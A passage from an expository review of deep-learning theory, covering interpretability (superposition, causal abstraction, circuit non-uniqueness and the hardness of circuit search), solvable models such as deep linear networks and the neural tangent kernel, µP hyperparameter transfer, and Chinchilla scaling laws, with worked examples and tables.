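The output reproduces a single active feature somewhat weakly and two active neighbours exactly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, the output contains neither of them and instead contains feature 2, which is absent from the input. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's interference by adding up its squared overlaps with all the others. Here the sum is 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5. When the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate a feature's direction as strongly as the feature itself does.

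Sparsity makes these errors tolerable because they occur only when at least two features are active. If the features occur independently, two or more are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90%. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space has far more room for features.

The last row of the table also shows a limit on what an interpreter can learn from an activation. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the activation is the same whether features 1 and 3 are both fully active or feature 2 alone is active at 0.618. An interpreter who assumes sparsity will choose the single feature, and will usually be right.

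Here the experimenters knew the true features because they had put them into the data. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition occurs in such networks, but say it is very unclear how much carries over to larger ones. No one has a list of the true features in a language model, so a researcher who recovers a thousand directions cannot check them against one.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

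Since inspection can leave a description ambiguous, researchers also change activations and observe the effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the two basic criteria. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither criterion covers what the component computes, so researchers study that with causal abstraction, which the same review credits to Geiger and others (2021).

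Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer 1 exactly when the inputs differ. It has two hidden neurons:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

It answers 1 if A − 2B is above 0.5.

| Inputs | A | B | A − 2B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher proposes that A stands for "at least one input is 1" and B for "both inputs are 1", and that the network outputs 1 when A is true and B is false. Another proposes that A records the first input and B the second, and that the network outputs 1 when they differ. Both explanations predict the correct output for all four input combinations, so comparing them with the network's outputs cannot show which is right.

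An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. If we run the network on (1, 0) but give B the value it has on (0, 1), the network still answers 1, because B is 0 on both inputs. This refutes the rival explanation, which predicts 0 because B would now record a second input of 1, matching the first. If we run the network on (1, 1) with the value of B from (1, 0), the total rises from 0 to 2 and the answer changes from 0 to 1. The "at least one, but not both" explanation predicts this, because setting "both inputs are 1" to false leaves "at least one" true. It correctly predicts the answer for all 16 ways of combining the value of A from one input with the value of B from another.

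In general, causal abstraction requires a mapping from the network's activations to the variables of the explanation. The explanation is correct if intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in the explanation. This defines faithfulness, and the example shows that the definition can rule out a description that fits every input. For a large network, though, researchers can try only a tiny sample of the possible interventions. They also have to limit which mappings they allow, because a complicated enough mapping could do the computing itself, and an explanation would then pass regardless of how the network worked. Researchers commonly allow only linear mappings, which brings back the assumption of linear representation.

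Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their philosophical account of faithfulness on the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. On this view, faithfulness is well defined in the sense that an interpretation can match the internal explanation more or less closely. But several explanations may still score perfectly on a well-defined measure of fit.

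### When several explanations pass

If we add two more hidden neurons to the network above, C = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and D = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and have it answer 1 when A − 2B + C + D is above 0.5, its answers are still correct, because the total is 0 for equal inputs and 2 for different ones. A and B alone give the right answer for every input, and so do C and D alone. These two circuits share no neurons and use different methods. A and B implement "at least one, but not both", while C and D implement "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A researcher who tests only for sufficiency will accept whichever circuit they find first. Both circuits fail a test for necessity, because the network still works when either one is removed. Neither test on its own would reveal that the network does the same job twice.

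A designer put the redundancy into this example, but trained networks have similar problems. Besides the digit classifier with its 3,209 circuits, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs, and enumerated every candidate explanation. They followed two strategies that researchers use in practice. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start from a candidate algorithm and use interventions like those above to look for a place in the network that implements it. Neither gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. With the second, several algorithms matched one network, and one algorithm matched it in different places.

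This shows that common criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers can check every candidate. A stricter criterion might still do so. Some of the rival explanations may also be compatible, as when one describes the same computation in finer detail than another. The networks were tiny. Larger tasks may rule out more candidates, although larger networks also contain many more.

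Joshi and colleagues describe this problem in terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are looking for, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for all hypotheses in such a set and different values for different sets. By this definition, "the circuit for this behaviour" is not identifiable from a sufficiency test in the four-neuron network, because two circuits pass it.

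Interpretability claims can be sorted into three levels, which a model's refusal of harmful requests illustrates. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use that information. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they influence refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that they are the refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt. The strongest kind of claim identifies which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence for a weaker claim does not justify a stronger one. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder describes the activations but doesn't show that its features are the only right ones.

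Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined 10 papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable. Instead, the papers tended to support those claims with good scores on measures such as faithfulness. Lin and Liu argue that this kind of validation does not establish identification. Two human coders checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately, so their audit is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

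Some uniqueness theorems exist. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot recover them separately. A theory of interpretability needs this kind of result because researchers can use it to decide what data to collect and to identify which ambiguity will remain. Someone still has to show that the assumptions hold for a real language model. Simon and colleagues cite the paper, along with work by Sharkey and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Greenspan and others, as part of a growing call for rigorous foundations for interpretability.

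Uniqueness may be more than most users need. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that people have used concepts not proved unique to make models refuse requests and to improve the play of chess grandmasters. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it supports prediction and control. That standard is reasonable for someone who can check the result directly, but riskier for an auditor. If the four-neuron network's answer were a dangerous behaviour, a laboratory that removed A and B would not stop it, because C and D would still produce it. In a language model, the second circuit might take over only on prompts that nobody had tested.

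### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even a unique explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it. 3Blue1Brown's digit classifier has 32 hidden neurons, so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of hidden neurons might form a circuit, and each additional neuron doubles that number. A good search method avoids trying them all, and Adolfi and colleagues studied when such a method can exist.

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the digit classifier, and treated each kind of circuit search as a computational problem. In one version, the task is to take a network, an input and a maximum size, and find a circuit within that size that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that this problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and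 most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks. It also remains hard, under all five notions of approximation they considered, when a circuit close to the smallest size is good enough or the method only has to work most of the time. It is also NP-hard to find the neurons whose removal changes the output, or neurons shared by every circuit that reproduces the output.

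The problem gets harder if the circuit must match the network on all inputs. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes one run, but checking it by brute force on every black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the all-inputs version of the problem belongs to a complexity class that is probably harder. They suggest that this difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit that matches the network on a test set fails on other inputs.

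Other searches are easy. An algorithm can quickly find neurons that respond to one given set of images and not to another, which is roughly how someone would look for edge detectors. An algorithm can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. If removing all of a network's hidden neurons changes its output for some image, the algorithm can start with the complete network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit, which needs the last neuron removed but may include others that are superfluous. A widely used automated method works in much the same way, removing a component if the effect on behaviour is small. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is why it often finds something interesting but not the smallest circuit.

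These are worst-case results, and training may produce networks with a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their proofs apply to transformers, the architecture of most language models, only when researchers search the multilayer perceptrons inside them neuron by neuron. NP-hardness also does not rule out practical success. Software can often solve large instances of other NP-hard problems, and the proofs show how to translate the single-input searches into one of those problems.

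A theory of interpretability could define a correct explanation exactly without giving an efficient way to find one. The definition would still be valid, but the theory would then have to show which weaker descriptions people can find and what they can safely conclude from them.

### Whether people could understand the explanation

A faithful, unique and discoverable explanation could still be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which conjectures roughly that people can come to understand the explanations that networks contain. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. They do not prove it, and a proof would probably require a precise definition of "understand".

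Grandmasters improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess-playing system, so people can learn at least some concepts that a machine developed first. But grandmasters are experts in a game with fixed rules, and a concept that improves their play may be only a small part of how the system chooses moves. Joshi and colleagues also warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structure. A researcher could therefore name a feature and mistakenly think she understood it.

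The principle can also hold to different degrees. A network might have an understandable explanation for its arithmetic but not for its writing style, and a safety auditor may need to understand only the parts relevant to dangerous behaviour. Simon and colleagues observe that functions that are meaningful to people are hard to characterise mathematically. Causal abstraction can establish that a direction plays a certain part in a computation, but whether "honesty" is a good name for that direction depends on what people mean by honesty.

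If the conjecture were false, much of mechanistic interpretability would fail, but a theory of interpretability could still be possible. It could include, for instance, a proof that a given network has no faithful description shorter than some length. The theory might also define the quality of an explanation by the estimates or proofs it yields, whether or not a person could follow it.

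## What can be derived: solvable networks and infinite-size limits

For a few simplified kinds of network, theorists can calculate the whole course of training in advance. An ordinary network is nonlinear in its inputs, because of functions like the ReLU, and nonlinear in its weights, because the layers multiply one another. Simon and colleagues point out that the mathematics can become tractable if a theorist removes either nonlinearity. It can also become simpler if the network is infinitely large. One of these idealised networks led to a recipe for setting the learning rates of large language models.

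### A two-layer network with an exact solution

Without the ReLU, a network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that it changes how the network learns.

In one simple task, a network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output should be 2.5 times the corresponding input plus 1.5 times the other. The inputs (1, 1) should then give (4, 4), and the inputs (1, −1) should give (1, −1). The network therefore has to multiply the sum of the inputs by 4 and their difference by 1. Singular value decomposition splits any linear task into such parts, called modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s, which is 4 or 1 here.

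Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights do not mix the modes. Each mode then develops independently of the others and depends on only two numbers: the weight a that leads from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and the weight b that leads from there to the output pattern. The network multiplies the pattern by u = ab, and the loss for the mode is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent follows

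τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a time of τ is 1,000 steps. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other weight, which is the smallest possible case of layers that depend on each other. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u, and

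τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time it takes to get from u₀ to u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

A mode is half learned when u = s/2, which happens at t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. From u₀ = 0.001, this is (τ/8) ln 3999 = 1.04τ for the mode with s = 4, and (τ/2) ln 999 = 3.45τ for the mode with s = 1. Solving for u instead gives the whole course of training:

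| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 16.99 |
| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | 16.57 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.24 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The error barely changes at first, drops steeply as the network learns the strong mode, levels off a little below 1, and then drops again. At 2τ, the network's output for the inputs (1, 0) is about (2.02, 1.97), although the correct output is (2.5, 1.5). It has learned what the two inputs have in common but still responds to both in nearly the same way.

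These stages come from the hidden layer. A network with a single layer of weights follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so starting from zero it half-learns every mode after 0.69τ, whatever the mode's strength. The stages also depend on small starting weights. From u₀ = 0.1, the two half-learning times would be 0.46τ and 1.10τ, a much smaller gap. Simon and colleagues call this tendency to learn a task one component at a time a greedy bias, and list greater depth and noise from small batches among other factors that strengthen it.

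Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on data describing 32 items by 1,000 features each. They generated the data from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches were similar. Linear networks with small random starting weights approximately followed the predicted curves, even though random weights mix the modes. A network with a nonlinear function called tanh did too, but Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task. A tanh network is almost linear while its weights are small, so the formula should describe its early training and become less accurate later. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, reports that the same mathematics reproduces some features of how children acquire concepts, such as learning broad distinctions before finer ones.

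The solution also describes what the network has learned by the end of training. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than the task has modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, one per hidden neuron. With one hidden neuron, the network in the example would learn to multiply the common part by 4 and would never learn the difference. The gradient is also zero at other weight settings, but these are all unstable, so a small disturbance is enough for training to leave them.

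For much deeper linear networks, Saxe and colleagues calculated that the best learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to depth. They also predicted that, with suitable starting weights, the number of training steps should level off as depth increases. Both predictions held when they trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits.

For this restricted class, theorists can use a few statistics of the data to predict the order and timing of learning, the internal representation and a good learning rate. But a linear network can only learn linear relationships, so it does badly on most tasks that people care about. Researchers are trying to extend the method to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for example, builds a theory of ReLU networks out of linear modules.

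### Freezing the gradient: the neural tangent kernel

The alternative is to keep the ReLU and make the network linear in its weights. If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side can be as complicated a function of the input as the network itself, but it is only a weighted sum of the changes in θ. To work out how such a network trains, a theorist needs nothing about the gradients except their products,

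K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and others introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It is the same product that estimates how a training step on insecure code changes a model's answer to an unrelated question, except that here it keeps its initial value throughout training. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the output for any input x changes at the rate

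df(x)/dt = K(x, x₁)(y₁ − f(x₁)) + K(x, x₂)(y₂ − f(x₂)) + …

with one term for each training example and time measured in units of τ. The kernel and the labels y are fixed, so these are linear equations, and linear equations have a known solution. With a single training example, the finished network outputs

f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the output before training. The single neuron wx + b is already linear in its weights, so the formula should be exact for it. Its kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. From w = 0.5 and b = 0, with the input 2 and the target 3, the formula gives an output of 2 + (9/5) × 2 = 5.6 for the input 4, the same value that gradient descent reaches.

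With many training examples, the ratio becomes a matrix calculation. The result is kernel regression, an established statistical method. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this replaces a non-convex training problem with a convex one, in which gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The kernel also determines how well the network generalises. Suppose that K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between two different inputs, and that the network's outputs start at 0. After training on the first input with the label 1, the network outputs 0.8 for the second. The squared error is 0.04 if the second input's true label is also 1, and 3.24 if it is −1. Both errors follow from the kernel and the labels alone. Since the architecture shapes the kernel, a theorist can work out which functions a given architecture will generalise well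 on, which is its inductive bias. Simon and colleagues report that formulas of this type accurately predict the average test error of linearised networks when the formulas account for the structure of the inputs. The same approach reproduces power laws in the loss.

The approximation holds if the gradients change little during training, which can be checked in the two-layer linear network. The gradient of ab is (b, a), so the kernel for one mode is a² + b² = 2u. The equation τ du/dt = 2u(s − u) is therefore a kernel equation whose kernel grows as the network learns. For the strong mode, it grows from 0.002 to 8. Freezing the kernel at 0.002 would give a predicted half-learning time of about 350τ, but the true time is 1.04τ.

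Now let both weights start at 10, and subtract the initial output of 100 so that training still begins at zero. To raise the output by 4, the weights only have to grow to 10.2. The kernel changes from 200 to 208, so the frozen kernel is nearly exact. Chizat and others (2019) called this kind of training lazy, because the output changes while the weights and internal representations barely do. Training that changes the representations substantially is called rich.

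Laziness is the main objection to the NTK as a theory of deep learning. An interpretability researcher who examined a lazy network would find roughly the random features it had before training. Simon and colleagues add that linearised networks often need far more examples than ordinary networks to learn the same task. When the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, a network that learns to pick out those directions provably needs fewer examples than a kernel method.

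### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The NTK attracted interest because very wide networks can be lazy without unusual starting values. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the result, proved by Jacot and others, that as every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed one and stays there for any limited training time. This result depends on how the output is scaled, so it doesn't apply to all wide networks. If it did, it would be hard to explain why large networks learn useful features.

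Consider one hidden layer of n neurons whose weights are all of order 1:

f(x) = n⁻ᵖ [c₁σ(w₁x) + … + cₙσ(wₙx)]

Before training, the terms have random signs and partly cancel, so by the central limit theorem their sum is about √n in size. During training, gradient descent adjusts all the neurons to reduce the same error, so their changes add up instead of cancelling. If each term changes by δ, the output changes by about n⁻ᵖ × nδ, so to change the output by 1, each term must change by about nᵖ⁻¹.

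| Output scaling | Initial output at n = 10,000 | Change per neuron needed to move the output by 1 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| width^(−1/2) | about 1 | about 0.01 | lazy |
| width^(−1) | about 0.01 | about 1 | rich |

Under the first scaling, each neuron changes less during training as the network gets wider, because the change in output is spread over more neurons. In the infinite limit, the output still changes but individual neurons don't. Under the second, the network's output starts close to zero, and its neurons must change substantially however many there are. Theorists first worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and later extended it to any depth. In the rich limit, they can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron, much as one describes a gas without tracking its molecules. However, the kernel is no longer fixed, so they can't reduce training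 to kernel regression.

The distinction also applies to small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. They varied only a constant that multiplies the network's output. With a constant of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the target network. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss still fell, so inspecting the trained networks would reveal the target's structure only in the first.

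Infinite depth involves a similar choice. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total. To keep the total finite as depth grows, theorists can multiply each contribution by either 1/depth or 1/√depth. The total changes smoothly from layer to layer with 1/depth, but behaves like a random walk with 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues note that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important.

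### From a limit to a recipe

The starting weights are only half of the problem, because the learning rate must also suit the width. Yang, Hu and others explain why in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using a linear network with a single input and a single output:

f(x) = (v₁w₁ + … + vₙwₙ)x

In the standard set-up, each w starts at about 1 and each v at about 1/√n, where n is the network's width. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds cwᵢ to vᵢ and cvᵢ to wᵢ, where the number c depends on the example and the error. The new output includes the term c(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is about cn. For the same c, this term is about 64 times larger at a width of 8,192 than at a width of 128, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one diverge.

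Dividing the learning rate by n would reduce the change in each w to cvᵢ/n. At a width of 8,192, that is about a millionth of c, so the input weights would practically stop learning. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, solves this by treating the layers differently. Each v starts at about 1/n, and the learning rate is 1/n for the v's and n for the w's. A step then changes each w by about c, and the changes in each layer shift the output by about c, whatever the width. µP also has versions for deeper networks and other training rules. Simon and colleagues describe a result from the underlying theory that every way of scaling a network with its width that keeps training stable and allows the network to learn leads to one of two limits, one with frozen features and one with features that evolve. µP gives the second.

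If a training step has the same effect at every width, the best learning rate for a narrow network should be close to the best one for a wide network. µTransfer relies on this. An engineer writes the large model in µP, searches for good hyperparameters on a small version, and copies them to the large one. Yang, Hu and others found that for simple image classifiers under the standard set-up, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

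They then compared µTransfer with direct tuning on a 40-million-parameter translation model, with equal computation for both methods and 25 repeats of each search. The median translation quality score was 35.33 with µTransfer from a 4-million-parameter model and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger for unlucky searches, with 25th-percentile scores of 35.27 for µTransfer and 33.62 for direct tuning. When they copied hyperparameters between the same two sizes without µP, training diverged.

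The experiments on larger language models were less controlled but more impressive in scale:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Loss with µTransfer | Loss of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | About one full training run of BERT-large | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of the cost of training | 1.98 | 2.03 |

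The GPT-3 model also performed about as well as a published model twice its size, but some of that gain may have other causes. The comparison model mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and numerical problems forced the researchers to train the µTransfer model at a higher precision than the others. The result shows that hyperparameters from a model 168 times smaller can work well, but not how much of the gain came from µTransfer. The translation experiment is better evidence for the method.

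### How far transfer holds in practice

Later work broadly confirms that µTransfer works, but questions the explanation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory for language models, cites extensive experiments by Lingle (2025) that support the method but show that it is sensitive to details of the architecture. Yang, Hu and others had already found that settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at every step), did not transfer well, and that transfer usually needed a small model with a width of at least about 256. *μpscaling small models* (2026) likewise reports that the small model often must be more than 100 neurons wide, and warns that transfer may not be equally robust for all tasks.

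The derivation of µP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width goes to infinity, that each layer's weight updates align fully with the activations they act on, and that the data set does not grow. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, observe that real language model training violates all three assumptions. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of large-scale training. For the rest of training, weight decay kept the updates similar across widths. On their account, µP mostly acts like a warmup, an initial period of low learning rate, and a modified warmup schedule could largely replace µP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also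 cites research that attributes µP's benefit mainly to early training.

Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different conclusion. They identified four differences between µP and a standard set-up in transformers trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and tested all 16 combinations on models of up to about a billion parameters. Nearly all of µP's advantage came from the learning rate of the layer that stores the word embeddings. When they raised this rate in the standard set-up to the level that µP prescribes, transfer became about as good as under µP. Some combinations transferred reliably without weight decay, and adding weight decay did not fix the unstable ones. These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that weight decay is always central. However, they ran each configuration only once and trained all the models on the same data set.

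This finding is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. The standard set-up in these experiments divided every learning rate by the width, as µP requires for the hidden layers. Hidden layers need that correction because each neuron adds up n terms, where n is the width, but the embedding layer doesn't need it because it only looks up a word. *Tensor Programs V* had pointed out in 2022 that dividing all the rates by the width would leave the embeddings of a wide model practically untrained. The theory did not predict that a slow-learning embedding layer makes the rest of training unstable.

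The violated assumptions do matter when the data grows with the model, as is usual for large language models. With 20 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of training data per parameter, Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer became less robust as they increased weight decay. A small error in the learning rate then no longer did less harm in wider models. They attribute this to the number of training steps, which the theory holds fixed but which here grows with the square of the width. They adjusted weight decay as other research suggests, but this solved only part of the problem.

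Each new architecture also requires new mathematics. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide what they believe is the first derivation for grouped-query attention, in which parts of a transformer share some weights. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends the method to models that combine transformers with another type of layer. It credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, though that proof covers only linear networks.

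*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls µP a notable achievement of the modern theory of deep learning. It produced a recipe that engineers had not found by trial and error. But µTransfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving with width. If the loss stopped improving too, there would be no reason to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* raises the question of why this happens but does not answer it. Simon and colleagues give a partial answer, citing evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly as width increases and roughly determine the best hyperparameters.

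### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Work on infinite-size limits is relevant to real networks only if real networks resemble infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to ideal models of infinite size. They compare it to simulating a flowing liquid on a grid. The liquid is continuous, a finer grid gives a more accurate answer, and a coarse grid's only advantage is that it takes less computation. A network's width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid.

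The same idea applies to other finite quantities, such as the learning rate. For the single neuron, one step at a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies the error by 0.5. Five steps at 0.01, which cover the same training time, multiply it by 0.59, and infinitely many infinitely small steps would multiply it by 0.607. At a learning rate of 0.2, this continuous approximation fails, because one step flips the error's sign without reducing its size, whereas the continuous process would multiply it by 0.14.

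If the hypothesis is right, a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one, apart from noise. Yang, Hu and others tested this under µP on four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768. The wider models matched or outperformed the narrower ones throughout training, except during one short period. They ran each width only once and think the exception was noise. Under the standard set-up, wider models sometimes did worse, so testing the hypothesis requires scaling the network properly.

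Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if someone found a general benefit of finite size that could not be had in any other way. Large learning rates and small batches seem like candidates, because both steer training towards flatter parts of the loss surface, which sometimes improves generalisation. But for training on the full data set, Cohen and others (2025) reproduced the effect of a large learning rate with infinitely small steps and an added penalty on curvature, so the benefit does not refute the hypothesis in that case. The hypothesis would be hard to refute, because a critic would have to rule out every possible substitute.

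The hypothesis is also still imprecise, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that "infinite" can mean several things. A network with infinitely many parameters and a fixed data set can fit its data perfectly, so this limit can't show how the loss depends on size. To study that dependence, theorists let the data and the network grow together at a fixed ratio, and the result can depend on the ratio. The two rules for infinite depth raise the same problem. Researchers have to specify which infinite network they mean before they can test whether a language model approximates it.

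### Depth, nonlinearity and realistic data together

*Neural networks* describes a gold standard for this kind of theory: an exact solution for training and test error at every moment of training, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. Each existing solution meets only part of this standard.

| Solvable model | Learns nonlinear functions | Representations change | Depth | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
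| Deep linear network | No | Yes | Any | Enters only through correlations |
| Linearised network (NTK) | Yes | No | Any | Can be realistic |
| Networks that learn a target with a few relevant directions | Yes | Yes | Mostly shallow | Usually random, bell-curve inputs |

The gaps appear in a network trained to answer 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If all four input combinations are equally common, neither input is correlated with the right answer, which is 1 half of the time whether that input is 0 or 1. Every mode therefore has strength zero, and a deep linear network learns nothing beyond the average. A linearised network can learn the task, but its hidden neurons would stay as they were at the start, so the theory could not predict neurons that come to represent "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1".

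Theorists have solved some networks that are nonlinear in both senses, including two-layer networks that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU, small networks that learn modular addition, and simplified versions of the attention mechanism in transformers. Simon and colleagues say that each captures part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged. The first open problem they list is finding a solvable model of learning that is both deep and nonlinear.

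The second problem on the list is that nobody can write down the full distribution of photographs or English sentences, as a theorist can for inputs assumed to follow a bell curve. A theory may not need the full distribution, though. The deep linear network uses only correlations, and Simon and colleagues suggest that other networks may also learn mostly from a small set of statistics. It is still unknown which statistics these are for images or text, and whether they stay the same throughout training.

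## What is known by measurement: scaling laws, curvature and the structure of data

Nobody can derive the outcome of training a large language model from its set-up, but researchers can train many networks, measure them and look for patterns. Physicists found several laws from measurements before they could explain them. Simon and colleagues warn that most measurable quantities in a network follow no simple law. The exceptions are usually averages over many weights or examples, and the most useful one so far is the loss on new data.

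### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. In 2020, Kaplan and others found that this loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how best to spend a fixed computing budget. They trained over 400 models, most with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

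L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 data points, which they reconstructed from the colours in a published figure.

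| Estimate | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was too big for its budget. A model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, should do better for about the same computation. They called this model Chinchilla and gave it 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, its predicted loss is

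L = 1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2085.43/27,737 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

For Gopher, the last two terms are 0.0503 and 0.1321, for a total of 2.000. The 2022 constants give 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.967 for Gopher, so both versions predict a lower loss for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests.

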